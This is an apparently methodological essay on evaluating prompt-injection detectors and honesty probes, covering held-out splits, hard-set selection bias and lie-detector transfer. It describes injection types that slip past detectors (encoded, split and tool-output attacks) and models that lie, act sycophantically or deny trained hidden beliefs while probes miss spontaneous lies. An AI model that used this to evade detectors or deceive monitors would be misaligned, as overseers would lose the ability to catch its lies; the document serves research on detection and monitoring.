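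Fomin pooled the predictions from all the sources to compute a single AUROC. Only about 2% of the malicious-benign pairs come from the same source. In the other 98%, the two scores come from different classifiers, each trained with a different source withheld. Comparing scores across classifiers can lower the AUROC, as it can with pooled folds, so part of the 8.4-point gap may come from the pooling.

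Pooling also hides how much the sources differ. Across the six mixed sources, the within-source AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold would suit all of them.

An evaluation can avoid missing AUROCs by leaving single-label sources out of the average. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) does this when it evaluates a commercial detector. It averages the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the sources where F1 is defined. The average is easy to interpret, but it excludes every benchmark that consists only of attacks.

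David and Fomin instead rank the malicious prompts from each source against one shared pool of benign prompts. This lets them compute an AUROC for all nine sources that contain attacks, rather than only the four that also contain benign prompts. The prompts' scores still come from different classifiers, so David and Fomin rely more on differences between methods than on absolute AUROC values. A researcher could avoid this problem by keeping the same benign prompts out of every training set, so that one classifier scores both the malicious and the benign prompt in each pair.

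Withholding whole sources can leave a test set with very unequal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, so accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four sources and tests them on five others. The paper's main jailbreak dataset is 55% malicious, but this test set is 97% malicious, so a detector that flagged every prompt would be 97% accurate on it.

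### Withholding types of attack

If two sources contain the same type of attack, withholding only one is a poor test of how a detector handles a new type. Fomin checked this by withholding whole categories. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% when one source was withheld to 44.6% when both were, so training on either source had helped the probe classify requests from the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell by only one point.

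*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* tests new types of attack on a dataset built to remove some obvious shortcuts. Most of its 5,441 synthetic prompts contain a task and a quoted document, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it. Malicious and harmless instructions appear in both places, so a rule based on position alone is only 54.4% accurate. Many harmless instructions also use typical attack words such as "ignore" and "override".

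These precautions weren't enough to make a random split informative. A fine-tuned classifier was 100% accurate on a random split. As noted in the previous section, 70.1% of the test prompts in that split shared an opening with a training prompt. The paper then withheld three types of attack: encoded or otherwise disguised instructions, instructions split into two pieces for the model to join, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every prompt malicious would have given an accuracy of 66.0% and an F1 score of 79.5%, slightly higher than the classifier's 77.9%.

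The second split also used new documents and new wording, so the withheld types aren't the only difference. But in a repeat of the experiment, where accuracy was 75.3%, the classifier still caught every attack of the types it had trained on. It caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the disguised ones, and the disguised attacks it missed account for 20 of the 25 points of accuracy it lost.

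The overall accuracy therefore depends on how many disguised attacks the test contains. This test had 300 among its 1,229 prompts, and with 30 instead, the same classifier would have been about 91% accurate. Detection rates for each type don't depend on that number.

The paper then added 24 disguised and split attacks to the training data. On a test set of the remaining attacks of these two types and 418 benign prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the original types nor a larger model had a comparable effect. The improvement also held for attacks whose templates and encodings differed from those in the 24 examples.

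The gain from the 24 training examples looks much less impressive in a test that includes harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks. None of the 418 benign prompts were encoded or split. A further test used 50 malicious and 50 harmless prompts in new disguises. The 24 examples raised the share of attacks caught from 23.3% to 96.0%, but they lowered the share of harmless prompts classified correctly from 92.0% to 9.3%. Overall accuracy fell from 58% to 53% on disguised prompts and from 86% to 68% on split instructions. The classifier had learned to flag the form itself, because every training example in that form was an attack.

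### Anomaly detectors that rank the withheld class backwards

Some detectors train only on normal data and flag whatever looks unusual. They seem well suited to unknown attacks because they need no examples of them. Researchers often test these detectors by withholding one class of a multi-class dataset as the "anomaly" and training on the rest.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show that a detector's measured performance can depend on which class the researcher withholds. They withheld each class in turn from three image datasets and tested three standard detectors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 43% of the AUROCs based on raw pixels and 50% of those based on a learned representation were below 0.5, the level expected from chance. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures, the figures were 3% and 23%.

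The score falls below chance here because the withheld class overlaps with the normal ones. The nine normal classes of photographs vary widely, so a typical picture from the tenth class may resemble many of them and look more normal than an odd picture from one of the nine. Similarly, a prompt filter could rate a malicious request phrased like an everyday question as more normal than a harmless but strange piece of code.

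The inversion isn't distributional bias, since the detector never uses labels and new pictures from the same classes should produce the same result. Reversing the scores wouldn't help, because the right direction depends on which class the next anomaly resembles.

Ascárate and colleagues propose checking how much the classes overlap before trusting such a test. For each item, they find the nearest neighbours and calculate the share that belong to other classes. The average share was about 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST and between 0.76 and 0.79 on CIFAR-10. If ten equal classes were completely mixed, it would be 0.9.

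A mistake in the split can produce the same symptom. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a document detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, a supposedly unseen class. The training data still contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Deleting the memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. Leaving test material in the training data usually inflates an ordinary classifier's score, but it lowers an anomaly detector's.

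The overlap measure may miss this error, because a class can form a separate cluster and still be in the training data. When Balachandran applied the measure to 52 cases, it did not distinguish the faulty splits from the clean ones. Checking that no training file contains the withheld class is simpler and more reliable.

### Matching the split to the claim

The right unit to withhold is whatever will be new to the detector after deployment:

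| Claim | What to withhold from training |
|---|---|
| The detector works on new requests from familiar sources | Whole families of related prompts |
| It works on prompts from a new source | Whole datasets, both malicious and benign |
| It catches new types of attack | Every example of a type, with harmless prompts of the same form in the test set |
| It works in a new setting, such as on the output of software tools | Every input in that format |

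The last two rows can give very different results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 released detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of benign inputs. PIGuard, the best on BIPIA, caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of attacks on AgentDojo, which tests AI agents that use tools. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose texts it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's text did not help once the format changed. For a detector that will screen tool outputs, a split that withholds attack texts but keeps other tool outputs in the training set would therefore not test the change in format, which is the main difficulty.

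Benign sources also need to be withheld, because developers use benign prompts to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used the curated instructions in Dolly to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of benign prompts. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of benign prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. A team that withheld only malicious sources would not discover the higher false-positive rate before deployment.

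Most products face more than one kind of unfamiliar input, so a benchmark may need several held-out sets. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps each source prompt and its rewrites on the same side of the main split, and adds separate test sets for obfuscated attacks, new domains and new structures. Reporting a score for each set shows which kinds of unfamiliar input the detector handles well, whereas a pooled average would depend on the size of each set.

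Withholding larger units also leaves fewer independent tests. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC, which is narrow because there are many prompts. But a claim about new sources rests on only the 17 withheld sources, where accuracy averaged 80.6% with a standard deviation of 16 points. If those sources were a random sample of possible sources, the standard error of that average would be about four points, and accuracy on the next source could easily be 60% or 95%.

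## Selecting test items because they are hard

Researchers can also choose test items by difficulty, whatever their source. A random sample of ordinary prompts may include very few that a good model gets wrong, so some benchmark developers keep only the items that an existing model fails on. Scores on the resulting test depend heavily on which model the developers used to select the items.

### Three hundred wrong answers

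Suppose a reference model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. A researcher then makes a hard test set from the 300 it got wrong. The reference model scores 0% on this set, while guessing at random would score about 50%.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can produce different answers. Suppose the model always gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. The hard set then contains the 200 it always gets wrong and about 100 of the even-chance questions. In a second run, the model gets about 50 of those 100 right, so its score on the hard set rises from 0% to about 17% although the model hasn't changed.

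A second model that is also 70% accurate on the 1,000 questions, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the reference model's, should score about 70% on the hard set. A weaker model with 60% accuracy and similarly unrelated mistakes would score about 60%, still far above the reference model. But a model closely related to the reference model would do badly. If it gives the same answer as the reference model on 90% of the hard set and 90% of the remaining questions, it scores 10% on the hard set and 66% on all 1,000.

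Selecting only the questions a reference model gets wrong can also unbalance the labels. If half the answers in the original set are "yes" and the model says "yes" too often, its mistakes might be 250 questions with the answer "no" and 50 with the answer "yes". A program that always answered "no" would then score 83%. Keeping equal numbers of each would fix the imbalance, but the reference model would still score 0% because the test would contain only its mistakes.

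Mistakes in the answer key are harder to remove. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 questions, and the reference model gives the true answer 95% of the time. The model gets about 49 of the other 980 questions wrong. The researcher also counts its true answers to 19 of the 20 miskeyed questions as errors. The hard set therefore has about 68 questions, and the key is wrong for 28% of them, compared with 2% of the original collection.

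### Filtering with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on real test sets. They used the AFLite algorithm, which trains many simple classifiers on one language model's internal representations and discards the test items that enough of them get right. They repeated the filtering with 18 language models on four datasets, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

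In one dataset, MNLI, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so chance accuracy is about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. After the test set was filtered with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which model was used for filtering. Phang and colleagues point out that some reordering is expected, because small differences can change the ranking when all the scores are close to chance.

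Noise doesn't explain why models scored so badly on sets filtered with their own base model. All but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a particular model and got immediate feedback on whether they succeeded. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it.

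Filtering with stronger models also left items whose labels human annotators agreed on less. These items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, but in each case comparisons between models then depend on the most disputed labels.

### Splits in a model's representation space

A test can also be hard because the training set contains nothing similar. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) describes such tests for hate-speech detectors. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the task, clustered posts by the similarity of the model's internal representations, and assigned each cluster entirely to the training set or the test set. In their harder version, the test clusters were neighbours, so the training set had few posts from that region of the representation space. The test set had 10% of the posts and the same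 mix of labels as the training set.

On a Reddit dataset, the F1 score for hateful posts was about 82% with a random split and mostly between 0% and 25% with the harder split. On HateXplain, which has three labels, the average F1 fell from 60–66% to chance level or below.

F1 scores fell below those of random guessing when a classifier never predicted one of the labels and predicted another in its place. HateXplain is 40% normal, 31% hateful and 29% offensive. A classifier that always predicts "normal" has an F1 of 0.57 for that label and 0 for the other two, which gives a macro F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for uniform random guessing. Yet its accuracy is 40%, higher than the 33% expected from guessing. A macro F1 below chance therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned the labels backwards, though an AUROC far below 0.5 might.

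The classifiers had still learned the task. On a random tenth of HateXplain that Züfle and colleagues had set aside beforehand, they did about as well as classifiers trained on a random split. The split was also hard for models other than the one used to make it, though slightly less so.

Requiring the test set to match the label mix may have contributed to the difficulty. Fine-tuning tends to separate the labels, so a compact region containing all three in the right proportions probably lies where the model confuses them. In the split made with RoBERTa, the test posts came from an area of mixed labels between the normal and hateful regions. Züfle and colleagues say that their splits probably underestimate real-world performance, whereas random splits often overestimate it. They recommend using their splits only for research.

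### A test that reverses the training answers

VQA-CP tests models on questions about images and is designed to be hard for models that guess the answer without looking at the image. Its developers grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their first few words and their answer, then randomly assigned each group to training or testing. As a result, among questions that start the same way, an answer that is common in training tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

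Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argue that most methods designed for VQA-CP gained by exploiting this known reversal. To demonstrate how much it is worth, they tested some deliberately useless methods. These are the results on yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Accuracy on questions held out from the training data | Accuracy on the VQA-CP test |
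|---|---|---|
| Guess according to training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Guess according to inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| The same model with its top answer ruled out | 44.1% | 82.4% |

The best published method in the comparison scored 72.8% on these questions, well below inverted guessing, which uses only the opening words of the question and no image.

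Developers could exploit the reversal without intending to. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all developers tuned their methods on the test set, which favours settings that push answers away from the training frequencies. They then checked performance on ordinary questions after retraining on the original dataset, where answers are more balanced and such settings reduce accuracy less. Teney and colleagues built a simple method of this type that scored 55.4% on the whole VQA-CP test, higher than any published method they listed, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary held-out questions from 64.7% to 54.2%.

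They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of question, with 8,000 randomly chosen training questions set aside for this. They also advise focusing on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, because inverted guessing gets almost none of those right. Honesty researchers reverse correlations to test lie detectors too, as the next section describes, and these tests lose much of their value if developers tune a detector to the reversal.

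### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

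The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. They attribute this to larger models being better at imitating human text, including its falsehoods.

They report scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, from which the scores on the filtered questions follow:

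| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (used for filtering) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The largest GPT-3 was about as truthful as GPT-J on the unfiltered questions but scored ten points lower on the filtered ones. It also scored below the 6.7-billion-parameter version on the full benchmark but above it on the unfiltered questions, so filtering accounts for the drop in truthfulness between the two largest GPT-3 models.

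Filtering doesn't explain the rest of the decline in truthfulness with model size. The smallest of the four GPT-3 models still did best on the unfiltered questions, and truthfulness also fell with size in the family that includes GPT-J, which wasn't used for filtering. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so odd phrasing is an unlikely cause. However, part of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers such as "I have no comment", which count as truthful.

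### Answering without the question

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that two simple test-taking rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on it without seeing the question. The first rule eliminates any answer that, if true, would make another answer true as well. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. The second rule picks the odd one out.

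The developers responded with a new version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. They found that models scored similarly on both versions, so earlier scores probably owed little to these rules. But the new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on the answer choices from half of the new version, without the questions. It picked the right answer 83% of the time on the other half.

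In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut that is easier to interpret. They gave a logistic regression six features of each answer, such as its length and how often it used negation or hedging. The regression was 68.9% accurate when both answers to a question were kept in the same fold. Removing the negation features lowered its AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. This shortcut comes partly from choosing hard questions, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. A developer who fine-tuned a model on some of the questions and tested it on the rest might therefore mistake a habit of denying things for greater truthfulness.

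Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the shortcut. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. But filtering against one classifier may not work against another. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that its developers had selected to make it harder to guess the answer from the choices. A classifier fine-tuned on the choices alone was 93% accurate on GoldenSwag and 87% accurate on HellaSwag.

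A more dependable solution is to write answer choices that mean nothing without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal exam questions in which every choice, such as "ii and iii", refers to numbered statements in the question. Asking for a free-form answer also works, because there are no choices to compare.

### Why developers still use hard sets

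Random sampling often misses rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing no failures.

Comparing two models that rarely fail is harder still. If one fails on 0.1% of requests and the other on 0.2%, each needs about 12,000 random requests before the difference is twice its standard error. If a hard set raises both failure rates 200-fold, to 20% and 40%, about 40 requests per model are enough. This saving relies on the set being equally hard for both models, which is unlikely if only one model's failures were used to choose the requests.

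OpenAI has made a similar case for its own refusal tests. When its models scored nearly perfectly on the standard set, OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for measuring small improvements, and introduced a harder one based on conversations with real users. It built this set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for challenging and representative prompts, which is better than relying on either alone.

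OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people paid or asked to attack the model. If Sol's failures helped determine which requests went into the test, some of Astra's lead would come from the selection. In the 1,000-question example, the reference model gained 17 points just by answering again.

### Claims that a hard set can support

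A single confirmed failure on a hard item proves that a model can fail in that way. Someone should first check the item by hand, because filtering for difficulty also collects mislabeled items.

A hard test set can also show that one method beats another on its items, provided that neither method's failures influenced the selection and nobody tuned either method on the test. Developers who try many training methods and report the best one introduce a further bias, which a later section covers.

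The score is not an estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. A researcher who drew the original pool at random and kept the discarded items can still recover that figure. In the example, the hard set was 30% of the pool, so a model's overall accuracy is

0.3 × (accuracy on the hard set) + 0.7 × (accuracy on the discarded questions).

A random sample of the 700 discarded questions is enough to estimate accuracy on them. In the reference model's second run, accuracy is 17% on the kept questions and 93% on the discarded ones, which combine to give the correct 70%. This correction isn't possible when people write every item to be difficult, because there is no representative pool to sample from.

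A hard set also cannot fairly rank the model used to select it against other models. Leaving that model out of the ranking helps, but its close relatives may also be at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models instead, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly. They add that this would require far more resources and would still tend to select items with disputed labels.

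## Testing honesty probes on new kinds of statement

Nobody can collect examples of every lie a language model might tell, so a lie detector has to work on kinds of lie that its training data didn't include. Researchers test this by training a probe on one kind of statement and scoring it on another. The probe sometimes scores far below chance on the new kind, and researchers disagree about what that means.

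### Training a truth probe

The simplest honesty probe is a truth probe, which separates true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used short statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". They ran each one through a language model and recorded the activations at the final punctuation mark, where the model seems to combine information from the whole statement.

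Each statement then corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe is a direction in that space. Logistic regression is one way to find the direction. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which takes the direction from the average of the false statements' points to the average of the true statements' points. A new statement's score is its position along this direction.

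Deception probes work the same way but have different labels. In a common design, the model processes the same true fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the fact. Developers leave out the last five tokens of the fact so that the probe has to rely on the model's apparent intention rather than on whether the sentence turns out to be true.

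### Why transfer scores can fall below chance

A probe could separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" by truth, or by whether the two names are associated. Both methods give the same answer on every statement of this form. But "Paris is not in France" is false even though the names are still associated, so a probe that relies on association would label it true, and would get every other negated statement wrong for the same reason.

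Marks and Tegmark measured the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to each statement's text. This probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and at −0.63 for their negations, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes accurately separated true from false statements about Spanish translations, where probable text is usually true, but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable text is usually false.

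Their explanation involves two features. One tracks truth in both datasets, while the other tracks truth in the first dataset and its opposite in the second. Suppose that true and false city statements differ on average by *t* along the truth feature and by *a* along the association feature, and that the two features are independent. A mass-mean probe weights each feature by its difference, so the average true city statement scores higher than the average false one by

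*t*² + *a*².

In negated statements the association feature is reversed, and the gap becomes

*t*² − *a*².

If *a* is larger than *t*, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. The table gives the AUROC for four such probes, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 along each feature:

| *t* | *a* | New city statements | Negated statements | Either kind, after training on both |
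|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The score on new city statements is the same in every row, so it can't show which feature the probe uses. Collecting more city statements wouldn't help, and reversing the probe would only move the errors from the negated statements to the ordinary ones.

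The last two rows both have transfer scores far below chance, but the activations lack a truth feature only in the last row. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement distinguishes the two cases because the association differences cancel. The probe then uses the truth feature if there is one and otherwise scores at chance.

Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated in the same direction. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in the early layers of the 13B model and in the same direction in later ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. They also found that training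 probes on statements together with their opposites made the probes more accurate on other datasets.

### Later tests across negation

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that such probes were not yet lie detectors, partly because they failed on statements containing "not", and they blamed the probing methods. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues instead attribute these failures to the language models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the stronger models, the type of probe made almost no difference.

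However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so six successes don't imply a useful detector. The failures also include both scores near 0.5 and scores far below it, which have different explanations.

The training and test statements also covered the same facts, so each negated test statement had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, as happens when a random split divides contrast pairs. A probe that had partly memorised its training statements would score too low even if it did not use association. Training on affirmative statements about some cities and testing on negated statements about others would remove this problem.

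Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on plain statements transfer to question answering. They used one right and one wrong answer to each of 50 questions from every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. They report that the probes generalized well, including when the prompt contained worked examples. The change of format is useful, but a right answer usually also fits its question better than a wrong one, so the probes could still rely partly on the association between question and answer.

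Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models, which have had only their initial training on general text, with versions that developers had fine-tuned on example answers. Laubrock asked each model whether city statements were true or false, trained a probe on the activations for ordinary statements, and applied it to 748 pairs of negated ones. Laubrock's results, converted to AUROC, are:

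| Model | Probe, base model | Probe, fine-tuned | Model's own answers, base | Model's own answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the probe ranked negated statements backwards until fine-tuning corrected the direction. The transfer test covers only these two models. The problem isn't universal, since the base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already answered the negated questions perfectly.

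Laubrock also trained probes on the negated statements, and these had an AUROC of 1 even in the base models. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but didn't use it in their answers. The probe scores alone don't support this conclusion, because when every statement contains "not", a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. A probe that detected only this mismatch would also have an AUROC of 1.

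A further experiment suggests that the explanation differs between OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the words of the statement into the base model, leaving everything else unchanged. In OLMo 2, copying them at layer 12 closed 82% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models' answers, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself. In Apertus, the same method closed at most 23% of the gap, and most of the change was in the activations after the statement.

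### From truth to lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A fictional truth, for example, is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they were trained on and transferred well among the five kinds.

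The probes did much worse on two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science question. A user who claims relevant expertise then proposes a different answer, and the model switches to it. In the honest version, the user proposes the answer that the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both versions, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Probes trained on ordinary truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on this dataset.

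In the other dataset, expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie because it violates what the user expects. Probes trained on ordinary truth again scored about 0.55. With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth would score close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would score close to 1, so a score near chance means the probes did not consistently follow either.

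In the reverse direction, probes trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is largely because the training data labelled true statements as lies, so anything the probes learned about literal truth would make them rank ordinary statements backwards. The sycophancy probe, whose labels have no such reversal, scored 0.60 on definitional statements.

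### Missing truth or a misleading training set

Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction can exist even if a probe trained on one domain doesn't find it. They trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain, so one direction could work across all of them. Some researchers take failed transfer as evidence that language models have several separate notions of truth, but this result is strong evidence that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction.

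The combined probe's high score is weaker evidence for a working lie detector. Ying and colleagues tested the probe by cross-validation, so they had trained it on other examples from every domain in the test. The score shows that one direction can fit the domains they collected, but not that the same direction would fit a new domain.

The combined probe could also rely on whether a statement complies with the user's request, rather than on whether it is true. Users expect a true statement after an ordinary request for a fact and a false one after an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe that detected compliance could do well on both. Detecting compliance would not explain success on the sycophancy data, but a probe can combine several signals.

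Ying and colleagues raise the related possibility that the general direction is a mixture of domain-specific ones. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along the general direction, its preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly, while most of the domain-specific directions raised it. The model may therefore not use the general direction to produce true answers, although the direction could still be useful for monitoring.

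Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation would test generality better. The study's closest result to such a test comes from probes trained on four ordinary kinds of truth and tested on sycophancy. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 0.62 in its chat version. Post-training therefore made transfer to sycophancy worse, although it improved transfer to negated statements in Laubrock's two models.

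Ying and colleagues also found that the geometry of two probes almost perfectly predicts transfer between them. If *w*A and *w*B are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, their measure of similarity is

*w*Aᵀ Σ *w*B / √(*w*Aᵀ Σ *w*A · *w*Bᵀ Σ *w*B).

This measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary angle between the directions explained 56%. The result is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B, trained on the test domain, is almost always right on that domain, so probe A will do well to the extent that its scores agree with B's. The measure helps explain past failures, but it can't predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

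The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues label a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role, even when the model is playing someone with false beliefs. If a model told to act dishonestly says that Paris is in Japan, von Klinski and colleagues would call this a lie, while Ying and colleagues would label it honest. No detector could do well under both definitions, so a low transfer score between datasets that use different definitions is not evidence about the model.

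### Lie types withheld from training

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains honest and dishonest replies from open-weight models in six kinds of situation, so researchers can withhold whole types of lie from training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trained probes on replies to instructions to deceive, and no factual statement appeared in both the training and test sets. With the most training data and full access to activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new replies of this type and 0.67 on types left out of training.

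The results behind the average vary widely. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.18 lower in a game where the model misdescribes itself, sometimes because a prompt tells it to. When the model deliberately chose a wrong answer for a user with harmful intentions, the AUROC was 0.49. This may be because the probe had learned to detect an instruction to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports label errors in the benchmark's harmful-intent setting, which could also have lowered the score.

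More training data sometimes made transfer worse. AUROC on new lie types held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the familiar type kept rising. A developer who decided how much data to collect by testing only on the familiar type would collect too much.

Ordinary held-out scores can be almost perfect even when transfer is worse than chance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on 80% of a deception dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. But a standard deception probe trained on paired instructions scored only 0.374 on the known-facts part of the MASK benchmark, where models lie under pressure.

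They raised this to 0.697 by training the probe on instructions about dishonesty under pressure. However, they tried 23 pairs of instructions and chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the test results. Across all ten datasets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Choosing a single probe with separate validation data raised it only to 0.721.

A detector can also get a high pooled score while missing one type of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector had an AUROC of 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test followed an added instruction to deceive. At its threshold, the detector caught only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

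The high pooled scores are what one would expect from a detector with this weakness. Spontaneous lies made up 271 of the 2,979 lies from the smaller model and 122 of the 2,928 from the larger one. If a detector ranked prompted lies perfectly and spontaneous ones at random, its AUROC would be

1 − ½ × (271 / 2,979) ≈ 0.95

for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. The study's explanation is that the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. That may be true, but subtle lies that nobody asked for are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

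### Lies instilled by training

An instruction to lie puts evidence of the lie in the prompt, so Cooney and colleagues also tested lies that models learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it when asked. One family of models acts on the belief that the user is female, for example by choosing feminine forms in French translations, but claims not to know the user's gender.

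Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. Their median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model that read the lying model's written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs.

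They needed that confirmation because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without having any belief about it. They examined seven earlier families of models trained for such tests and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A detector may therefore score near chance on one of these models because the model isn't lying.

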